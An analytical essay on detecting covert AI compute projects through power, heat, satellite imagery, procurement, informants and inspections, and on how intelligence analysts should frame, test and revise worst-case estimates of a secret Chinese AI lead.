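A large AI project needs a lot of electricity, however well its owner hides the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents of that generation would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

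Newer chips reduce this figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Less efficient chips increase it, so export controls that keep the best chips out of China also make a Chinese project harder to hide. The table assumes that the power for cooling changes in proportion.

| Chips that provide a million H100-equivalents | Power needed |
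|---|---|
| Half the performance per watt of Colossus | 3 gigawatts |
| Same generation as Colossus | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Two years newer | About 590 megawatts |
| Four years newer | About 230 megawatts |

Spreading the chips across more sites doesn't change their total power draw, but it makes each site less conspicuous. A hundred sites with 10,000 Colossus-generation chips each would draw 15 megawatts per site, and a thousand sites with 1,000 chips each would draw 1.5 megawatts per site. China's power stations generate more than 1,100 gigawatts on average, so nobody would notice 1.5 gigawatts in the national statistics, and monitors would have to find individual sites.

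Spreading a project across many sites also increases the chances of discovery. If each of a thousand sites had an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that all of them would escape discovery is about one in 23,000. With a hundred sites, it is 37%. Finding one site may not expose the others, and all of them might escape discovery for the same reason, but more sites also require more deliveries, repairs and staff.

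The power available at a known site limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI estimates how much power a data centre can use by counting the cooling towers and chillers in satellite images. For Colossus, this method gives between 200 and 500 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for 130,000 to 330,000 chips, so a worst-case estimate based on the cooling equipment would be about 1.7 times the true number. This error is modest compared with the errors in estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

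Power use can also mislead an analyst about what a building is for. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. A state could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power.

Whether anyone would notice the heat depends on where it goes. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would give off between 150 and 200 megawatts. They estimated how much it would warm the water flowing past:

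temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Finding no warm patch by satellite is good evidence against a large cluster in a lake but weak evidence against one on an open coast. On the coast, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would limit the warming from a 200-megawatt cluster to 0.3°C, assuming the cluster is 100 metres wide and the mixed layer is 10 metres deep. Natural changes in sea temperature would hide that from a satellite. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm surface layer doesn't mix with the colder water below.

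### Satellite images

Satellites are much better at following the construction of a known data centre than at finding an unknown one, according to a study by the Federation of American Scientists. The study's first case was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The steelwork did not seem to be nearing completion until August. An analyst who relied on Khazna's announcement would have overestimated the country's progress.

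Satellite images taken during construction can also show what the finished roof will hide, such as the layout of the foundations. Analysts can use that layout to estimate how many rows of computers will fit. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so the images can reveal new capacity well before it opens.

The only measured detection rate comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program found every test site using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

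A perfect score in one test doesn't prove that the program will always work. The paper doesn't give the number of large sites, but if there were 30, a program that finds only 90% of such sites would have had about a 4% chance of finding them all. More importantly, the owners of these sites had not tried to hide them.

The results do fit what an analyst can see from above. A site with 10,000 H100s usually needs cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

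Images can therefore rule out a large data centre at a place that analysts have examined well, unless its owner has disguised it, but they can't rule out many small ones. Even if a rival uses disguise, there is still an upper limit, which depends on how much industrial activity it could pass off as something else.

### Purchases, staff and informants

Procurement records can prove that a rival has bought something, but they reveal little about what else it has. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. It reports purchases of advanced American chips and of AI models trained on American hardware or distilled from American models. An army that wanted to hide a program would not advertise its purchases, so finding no such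 documents would be weak evidence that it had no program.

Trade records have the same limitation. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro smuggling case alone.

Suppliers can help monitors find a site even if its chips were smuggled. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips. A company that orders enough transformers and cooling equipment for a large data centre, but has no known site for them, would be worth investigating.

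Staff movements are harder to interpret. If leading researchers stop publishing and move to the same unfamiliar employer, they may have joined a secret project, or their new company may have stricter publishing rules. If nobody moves, a secret project may still be recruiting people whom outsiders don't follow. Watching researchers will also become less useful if AI takes over more of their work, because a secret project could then operate with fewer of them.

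Informants can reveal things that satellites can't, such as a secret training method or the test results of an unreleased model. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will flood the world with false information and may make electronic communications less secure. But it warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate, which could make it harder for spies to meet their sources.

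*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes the common objection that a project is more likely to leak the more important it is and the more people know about it. The Soviet biological weapons program shows roughly how slowly leaks can happen. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees, it accumulated about 450,000 person-years of work in the 15 years before a senior insider defected. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 2,000 employees would have about a 2% chance of such a defection in five years. One case can't establish a reliable rate, and intelligence agencies might recruit someone inside a Chinese laboratory sooner.

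A single informant can be wrong or dishonest, as Curveball was about Iraq. Analysts can check an engineer's report of a secret cluster of 100,000 chips by looking for the electricity and buildings it would need, but a report of a secret algorithm is much harder to check without the code or a model that uses it.

### Inspections

On-site inspectors can set a much firmer ceiling for a particular site because they can count the chips, and they can also learn something about capability. Under proposals for international AI agreements, inspectors would watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a developer's declared work. A successful rerun would confirm that the chips had done that work and not something else.

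Inspection requires an agreement that gives inspectors access, and the rival could still have undeclared clusters at other sites. Inspectors would also need to check that a declared data centre had no hidden rooms. No one has measured how often they would find a hidden room or an undeclared cluster.

A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be evidence of a hidden AI program, depending on which other inspections it accepts. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would arouse suspicion if it rejected underwater surveys or regular inspections of its coast. That is reasonable if the state has accepted similar inspections elsewhere. But a government that refuses all foreign inspectors may be protecting ordinary military secrets, so its refusal is much weaker evidence of a hidden AI program.

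### A covert project under an agreement

A covert project is the hardest case because its owner can plan around all these methods. The most detailed public model comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 9 July 2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit.

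The group's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could still hide. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement of the plan are competent. It estimates with 80% confidence that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

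In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the true figure is above its upper end, so 1.4% is not a firm upper limit.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, says monitors could find 98.5% of chips. The other 1.5% is the upper end of the interval, so it is a cautious figure rather than the central estimate.

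#### What the estimate assumes

The interval describes what China could hide under a working agreement, so it isn't an upper limit on what China could hide today. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3% of the world's AI compute, more than twice the model's upper figure. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, which China would have to declare under the agreement but doesn't have to declare now.

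In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Outsiders using public sources have located only 15% of the chips. Declarations, company records and inspections would have to cover most of the rest, and the model's figures depend on how well they did so.

The team reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions while writing the supplement. The public evidence contains no measured detection rate for hidden sites. Their interval is best understood as a careful judgment about what monitoring could achieve if it worked.

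#### Why a small share might still be enough

The authors mainly argue that a covert project would have too few chips to keep up. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as many. Even if its training methods were ten times as efficient, it would have a twentieth as much effective compute. A project at the upper end of the range, with the same efficiency advantage, would have a little over a quarter. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors expect a covert project to need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage.

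Critics reply that someone might find a far more efficient way to build AI, so that even a small hidden cluster would be enough. One commenter considered a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which by some estimates could perform over a million times as many calculations per second as a human brain. If developers learned to use computers as efficiently as the brain appears to work, the project would have more than enough computing power. Proponents of the plan agree that better algorithms could spread to a covert project, so the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress and rely more on adding chips. This may help, but it can't guarantee that nobody will find a far more efficient method.

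The comparison with monitored projects is also weak because a covert project would not have to stop when they do. Under Plan A, the two countries would stop making their AI systems more capable in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant people, and spend roughly ten years using them to solve safety problems. Having 200 times as many chips would help the monitored projects reach that level sooner, but it wouldn't keep them ahead indefinitely if they stayed there.

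#### Where could it put the chips?

A large AI cluster would probably be easier to hide in ordinary-looking industrial buildings than in the sea. Teague and colleagues found that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 75 to 100 large pods and power cables that perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Monitors can track those ships and watch the shipyards that could build the pods.

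Repairs would also be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a connection, which is difficult on the seabed. A state could install spare equipment and leave faulty parts idle, but that would cost more and take longer.

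Sound would be of limited help in finding the pods once they were running. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the transformers, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Hardware in a disused mine would be easier to maintain than hardware on the seabed. An ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff there would seem normal. But the building might also be easier to detect once the hardware was running, because the heat would enter the air rather than the sea.

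### Could Beijing's military complex hide a data centre?

Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that China could hide a very large AI data centre in a military complex it is building southwest of Beijing. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Webster notes that the site covers about 1,500 acres, shows signs of underground construction and has a military purpose that would explain heavy security. He also thinks a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

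He admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal it. He says only that the complex "may" serve this purpose. But one would also expect a military command centre to be large and secure and to have underground works, so these features do little to distinguish the two explanations.

The claim becomes much easier to test once it includes a number of chips. Webster argues that one huge campus would train models better than several separate ones. If so, a million Colossus-generation chips would need about 1.5 gigawatts at a single site, and even 100,000 would need 150 megawatts. Analysts could look for large substations, power lines, generators and cooling equipment, including in older images taken before builders covered the site.

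An underground reactor could make power lines unnecessary, but it would add to the heat. A nuclear power station typically gives off about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity it produces, and the computers turn almost all of that electricity into heat too. A 150-megawatt data centre with its own reactor would have to get rid of about 450 megawatts of heat.

The lake is also less helpful for concealment than Webster suggests, because calm water hides heat poorly according to the formula that Teague and colleagues used. If the lake stayed as cool as similar lakes nearby, that would be evidence that it was not cooling a large data centre, although the site might send its heat elsewhere.

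Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance that the complex contains at least 100,000 AI chips. If a quick search of public sources had a 10% chance of finding such a site, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 4.5%. If a specialist survey of power, heat and construction had an 80% chance, finding nothing would lower it to about 1%. Webster calls his review preliminary and non-specialist, so his failure to find evidence should not change anyone's view much.

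Such a survey could also set a ceiling without ruling out AI computing. If analysts were confident that the complex could draw no more than 30 megawatts for computers, they could conclude that it could run at most about 20,000 Colossus-generation chips. Someone could still claim that it had a small cluster for military work, but not that it had one of the world's largest AI data centres. If they then claimed that the missing chips were spread across hundreds of other sites, analysts could look for separate evidence of that.

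### What a limit on size allows a rival to do

A ceiling on the number of chips also limits how much training a rival can do in a given time. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 training run, one H100-class chip performs about 10²² calculations in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed AI agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how many chips a hidden project would need to reach each limit in a year, and how visible a single site of that size would be.

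| Training calculations in a year | Chips needed | Power | How visible one site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 100 | 0.15 megawatts | Fits in a shipping container |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁶ | About 10,000 | 15 megawatts | Usually visible unless disguised |
| 10²⁷ | About 100,000 | 150 megawatts | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

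Current monitoring could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ calculations, but it could help enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ only if it also accounted for nearly every chip. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have only 0.25% of the world's compute, yet it could repeat V3's main training run about 1,600 times in a year.

Production records and evidence about chipmaking equipment and power can set an upper limit on the estimated size of a program, and satellite images can help if its sites are large. To estimate capability from size, an analyst still has to assume how efficiently the rival uses its chips. Informants and inspectors who can examine the training methods could narrow the range of plausible assumptions. Tests of released models can only raise the lower limit on the rival's estimated capability.

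## When is it reasonable to keep a worst-case estimate that evidence has not confirmed?

A government can reasonably prepare for a hidden rival program that probably doesn't exist, provided that preparing is cheap and a surprise would be disastrous. It should still lower its estimate of the probability when good searches find nothing. Defenders of worst-case estimates often have a sound argument for preparing but mistakenly use it to defend their estimate of the probability.

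### The case for preparing anyway

Confirmation can come too late. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. The Soviet biological weapons program is a good example.

Reassuring estimates can be as hard to falsify as alarming ones. Jervis gives two examples in an earlier article, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). In 1978 American analysts believed that the Shah of Iran would crack down on unrest if it became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that he was still in control. He lost power early the next year. In 1941 Stalin and most British officials expected Hitler to make demands before attacking the Soviet Union, and only the attack could prove them wrong.

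A simple rule tells a government when to prepare without confirmation. It should act if:

probability × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose a surprise would cause a country a loss of 100 units, and a hedge costing 5 would prevent the whole loss. The hedge is worth buying if the probability of the surprise is above 5%. An analyst who starts at 30% and finds nothing in a good search ends up at about 4%. The expected loss is then about 4, so the government should not buy the hedge. If the search was poor, the analyst is still at 26%, and the government should buy the hedge because the expected loss is about five times what it costs.

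The rule also shows how much a search is worth. At 30%, a government that doesn't search should buy the hedge for 5. If it makes the good search first, it has a 27% chance of finding a program and buying the hedge in time, and a 3% chance of missing one and losing 100. Its average cost is then 0.27 × 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.35, so it should pay up to 0.65 for the search. The poor search is worth nothing for this decision, because the government should buy the hedge whatever the search finds.

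The rule gives no reason to raise the probability. An analyst who reports 10% instead of 4% because a surprise would be terrible counts the loss twice, since the calculation already includes it. Other officials may then use the 10% for a different decision, such as whether to sign a treaty, without knowing that it includes a safety margin.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same confusion when he tracked the forecasts of 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some experts whose forecasts had failed said they had made the right mistake, because an error in the other direction would have been more dangerous. That can be a good defence of a policy, but the forecast was still wrong. A forecaster who won't admit this has no reason to make a better one.

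#### When the possible loss is enormous

Some people who worry about a secret AI lead fear it could result in human extinction or permanent domination. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a hedge that costs 5 falls from 5% to 0.005%. No realistic search could bring the probability that low, so the rule seems to justify the hedge whatever the evidence.

This argument works only if the hedge can't cause a comparable disaster. Speeding up AI development to stay ahead of a possible rival might cause a catastrophic accident. A hedge isn't justified if it is more likely to cause such a disaster than to prevent one, however large the loss it is meant to prevent.

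Analysts may be unable to put a meaningful probability on a hidden program. They could instead use the maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 without the hedge and 5 with it, so they would choose the hedge. But the result depends on which outcomes they list. If they add the possibility that the hedge provokes a war with a loss of 200, they would choose to do nothing.

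### What preparation can cost

Garthoff argues that Cold War analysts who saw an overestimate as mere over-insurance treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as given, and hardly ever considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to American policy. An alarming estimate could therefore help create the threat it described. In the same way, an American laboratory that speeds up because China might be ahead gives Chinese laboratories a reason to speed up too.

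Garthoff concludes that American intelligence agencies generally overstated the Soviet threat, but he finds it difficult to judge how much this influenced American defence programs. The United States usually did not design its forces to match Soviet ones. The Cold War record therefore shows that overestimates were common, but it is weaker evidence that they drove the arms race.

Worst-case assumptions can also make a government miss a chance for an agreement. In November 1988, American intelligence agencies were unusually certain that the Soviet Union and its allies would reject a NATO proposal that required them to give up many tanks and NATO only a few. In a December estimate, they judged it prudent to wait before concluding that Soviet military thinking had changed. Less than a week later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 and withdraw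 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Within two years, the Soviet side had accepted the terms on tanks. The agencies' caution may have done little harm because Gorbachev acted without waiting for the Americans, but a leader who needed an encouraging response first might have given up.

An AI agreement could allow inspections, which are one of the few ways to set a firm upper limit on what a rival is doing. A government that refuses to negotiate because it fears a hidden program therefore gives up some of the evidence that could reduce its fear. Suspicion is already an obstacle on both sides. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's call for American laboratories to pace their progress. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The two governments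 plan to begin an AI safety dialogue in November.

The most dangerous response to a worst-case estimate is to sabotage a program that turns out to be harmless. For actions like this, the rule needs another term. A government should act if:

probability × loss avoided > cost of acting + (1 − probability) × harm done if there was no threat

The table applies this to three responses. The numbers are only illustrative, and each response is assumed to prevent the whole loss of 100.

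| Response | Cost | Harm if there was no threat | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix known weaknesses in important software | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Build reserve computing capacity | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Sabotage the suspected site | 5 | 40 | 32% |

A 4% chance of a hidden program justifies only the first response, and a 26% chance justifies the first two but not sabotage. So two officials can share an estimate and disagree about what to do, and saying "we must take the threat seriously" does not settle which response is reasonable. Schneier complains that worst-case thinking replaces risk analysis with speculation. That criticism applies to a government that moves directly from a frightening possibility to the most aggressive response, but not to one that fixes its software after calculating that the risk justifies doing so.

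Better estimates do not always lead to better decisions. Jervis believes better analysis of Iraq would have made the agencies less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusion. He also doubts that an estimate that accurately reflected the available information would have changed the decision to invade. Still, a less certain estimate weakens the case for actions that require high confidence, and if the estimate states its uncertainty, a government that acts anyway does so knowingly.

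### When the worry moves to a new measure

Americans who worry about China's AI progress have considerable evidence that Chinese models are behind. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues in the article on pacing that test results don't settle the matter for them because they find other reasons to worry. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, none of them had a clear answer. She examines six common arguments that China is catching up or winning. Three concern the resources that go into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens after a model is built (its commercial success, the use of open-weight models and how widely AI spreads).

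Qian answers the claim about talent by pointing out that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. The retention figure is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, as is true of many at DeepSeek. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but someone who fears China could take that as a sign of unusual efficiency.

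China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian mainly argues that power can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Her other reply, that China has less electricity per person, is weaker because a data centre needs spare power in one place, not a high national average.

She observes that Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western internet. Raw data also matters less than it used to. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, which uses most of this text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Later training needs specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy.

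#### Does the worry really ignore the evidence?

Some of what American officials say fits Qian's account. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played recordings of two cabinet members in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The statements are compatible, since Bessent's is an estimate and Burgum's is a goal. But if the United States must avoid losing whatever the sacrifice, no estimate of its lead will ever be reassuring enough.

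The reaction to Kimi K3 in July suggests that the worry does respond to evidence about capability. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said the release had left everyone in the American AI community a little afraid, after months in which the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead. If he is right, confidence rose while Chinese models looked weak and fell when a strong one appeared, as it should. This is one person's impression, but Qian's evidence about what people in Washington believe also comes partly from conversations. Part of the worry probably changes with test results, and part of it doesn't.

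#### A fair correction or an escape?

Changing the measure can be good analysis, as when analysts of Soviet missiles began to count warheads as well as launchers. A JPMorganChase report on competition between the United States and China recommends looking beyond current capability to slower-moving indicators of where it is heading. Qian mostly asks whether an advantage would matter during a short American slowdown. Electricity could matter little during that period but a great deal in 2032 if China has solved its chip shortage.

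The best clue to whether keeping an estimate is reasonable is often the history of the argument for it. If an analyst wrote in 2024 that cheap power would give China an advantage from 2030 onwards, citing electricity in 2026 is consistent with that view. But suppose the analyst had predicted that Chinese models would lead by 2026, and brought up electricity only when they didn't. The new argument may still be correct, but the analyst should first lower the probability of the old claim. If the analyst stays just as alarmed and changes only the reason, the failed prediction has had no effect on the estimate.

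To correct an estimate fairly, an analyst also has to explain how the new measure would produce the feared result, by when, and what evidence would count against it. The table gives one example each for talent, electricity, data and adoption. The adoption example covers Qian's other three arguments.

| Measure | How it could help China lead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | More leading researchers work in China and find better methods | Few return, and methods developed in China gain no ground |
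| Electricity | Cheap power lets China run many less efficient chips | Power stands idle because there are too few chips |
| Data | Specialised training data makes models better in some fields | Chinese models lag just as much in those fields |
| Adoption | Users provide money and feedback for better models | Use spreads, but the lag stays the same |

Evidence of adoption needs special care because it often supports a different claim. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model, and that China is therefore promoting cheap open-weight models abroad. Williams (2026) similarly warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Trivium China provides some evidence for this, reporting that about 70% of the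 derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, build on Chinese ones.

China could win most of the world's users with models that are six months behind. Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese models lag by several months or more and that Chinese policymakers mainly want to apply AI across the economy. Someone who used to say that China was secretly ahead can reasonably decide that adoption matters more, but this is a new claim, and evidence for it doesn't make a secret lead more likely.

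### How to write an estimate that can fail

An estimate can be tested only if its author says what would happen if it were wrong. Jervis found that intelligence analysts often relied on beliefs that no evidence could falsify, and did not ask what they should expect to see if those beliefs were right. He also criticises them for ignoring what they could learn from the absence of evidence.

American intelligence agencies already have rules against some of these habits. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees them, requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgment. They must consider alternatives when an unlikely event could have serious effects, and must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being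 wrong.

The directive also gives each expression of probability a numerical range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are helpful but too wide for some decisions. If a hedge costs 10 and the possible loss is 100, the threshold is 10%, and an official who reads "very unlikely" can't tell whether the chance is above it. The words can also mislead, because "unlikely" sounds like a reason to relax even when it describes a 26% chance, which easily justified the hedge that cost 5.

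A percentage avoids both problems. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. Analysts who worry that a figure such as 10% looks more precise than their evidence can give a range, or explain how confident they are in the basis for the figure. However, the National Intelligence University reports that agencies used the term "confidence" inconsistently because an earlier version of the directive did not define confidence levels.

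#### Looking for evidence that separates the explanations

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method for comparing explanations. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then removes any evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst then tries to disprove each explanation and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few important items of evidence. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University summarise the last of the eight steps as treating the conclusion as tentative and specifying in advance what could change it.

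An analyst assessing the claim that a Chinese company is secretly ahead should not count secrecy at Chinese laboratories as evidence, because it would be expected whether they were ahead or behind. Alibaba's alleged copying from Claude should count as evidence against a secret lead. But that evidence depends on Anthropic's records, so the analyst should also check what the conclusion would be without it.

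Intelligence agencies adopted techniques such as Heuer's method to help analysts avoid bias, but the method does not guarantee better judgment. In an experiment with 50 analysts, Dhami et al. (2019) found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour an existing belief, and their results suggested that it could make judgments less consistent. When a program may be hidden, analysts also cannot disprove the hypothesis that the rival is deceiving them unless they specify what the deception would require.

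#### Rewriting a claim about a secret lead

Some forecasts of Chinese AI progress already include dates. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu AI expected China to have a model on par with Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, and that the American think tank IAPS put the date at February 2027. Both forecasts can be proven wrong, although people could still argue about what "on par" means. Naming a test and a score in advance would prevent most of that argument.

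The claim "China may secretly be ahead in AI" has no date, measure or probability. The table shows one way to rewrite it, with probabilities that are only examples.

| Part of the estimate | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The score that a developer's best unreleased model would get on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Claim | A developer in China has one at least five points above the best American model on public sale |
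| Date | 31 December 2026 |
| Probability | 10% |
| First finding that would lower it | By 31 March 2027, no Chinese developer has released a model at that level |
| Second finding that would lower it | By the same date, intelligence sources inside Chinese companies have not reported one |
| Assumed detection probabilities | 50% for releases, 20% for intelligence sources |
| Result | Recorded on 1 April 2027 |

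Five points is about four months of progress at the recent pace, and well above Epoch's one-point margin for a tie. The deadline for releases has to be early. By the end of 2027, a Chinese developer could reach the required score through ordinary progress, so a release that late would be weak evidence of who was ahead a year earlier.

If no such model appears by the end of March, the probability falls from 10% to about 5.3%. If intelligence sources also report nothing, and the two checks are independent, it falls to about 4.3%. That is below the 5% threshold in the first example, so the hedge is no longer worthwhile.

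The company may be keeping its model secret for longer, but the estimate already allows for this, because a detection probability of 50% means that half of such models would stay hidden past the deadline. Citing secrecy again in April to defend the estimate would count it twice. Anyone who thinks that a Chinese state program would never release its model should make a separate estimate for that program, with its own probability and a check on its chips or power supply.

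The comparison with models that American companies sell to the public is a compromise. A lead over their unreleased models would matter more, but most outsiders could not check it. A government with access to the companies' internal test results could use the unreleased models for the comparison instead.

#### Keeping the record

Analysts learn little from their mistakes if they correct them without acknowledging them. By 1982, Garthoff writes, CIA analysts had noticed that American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces had been too high since the mid-1970s. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but building all the weapons would have required a huge increase in Soviet spending. Even the low forecasts were too high. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet analysis office proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but it did not get into the estimate. The agencies kept lowering each year's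 figures when those figures proved wrong, but generally did not change the forecasts for later years.

The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts, reveals such errors. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If there is no hidden program, a forecast of 4% scores 0.0016 and a forecast of 26% scores about 0.07. If there is one, they score about 0.92 and 0.55. One result can't show that 26% was wrong, but if an analyst gives 26% to a hundred separate claims and only three come true, the analyst has been exaggerating.

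Some questions about hidden programs may take decades to resolve, so analysts also need to forecast things they can check sooner, such as the score of the next Chinese model or Huawei's output of chips. If an agency publishes its list of findings, the rival could learn what to hide. The agency can avoid this by keeping the list secret and giving a dated copy to an inspector or a legislative committee, who can later compare it with what the analysts say.
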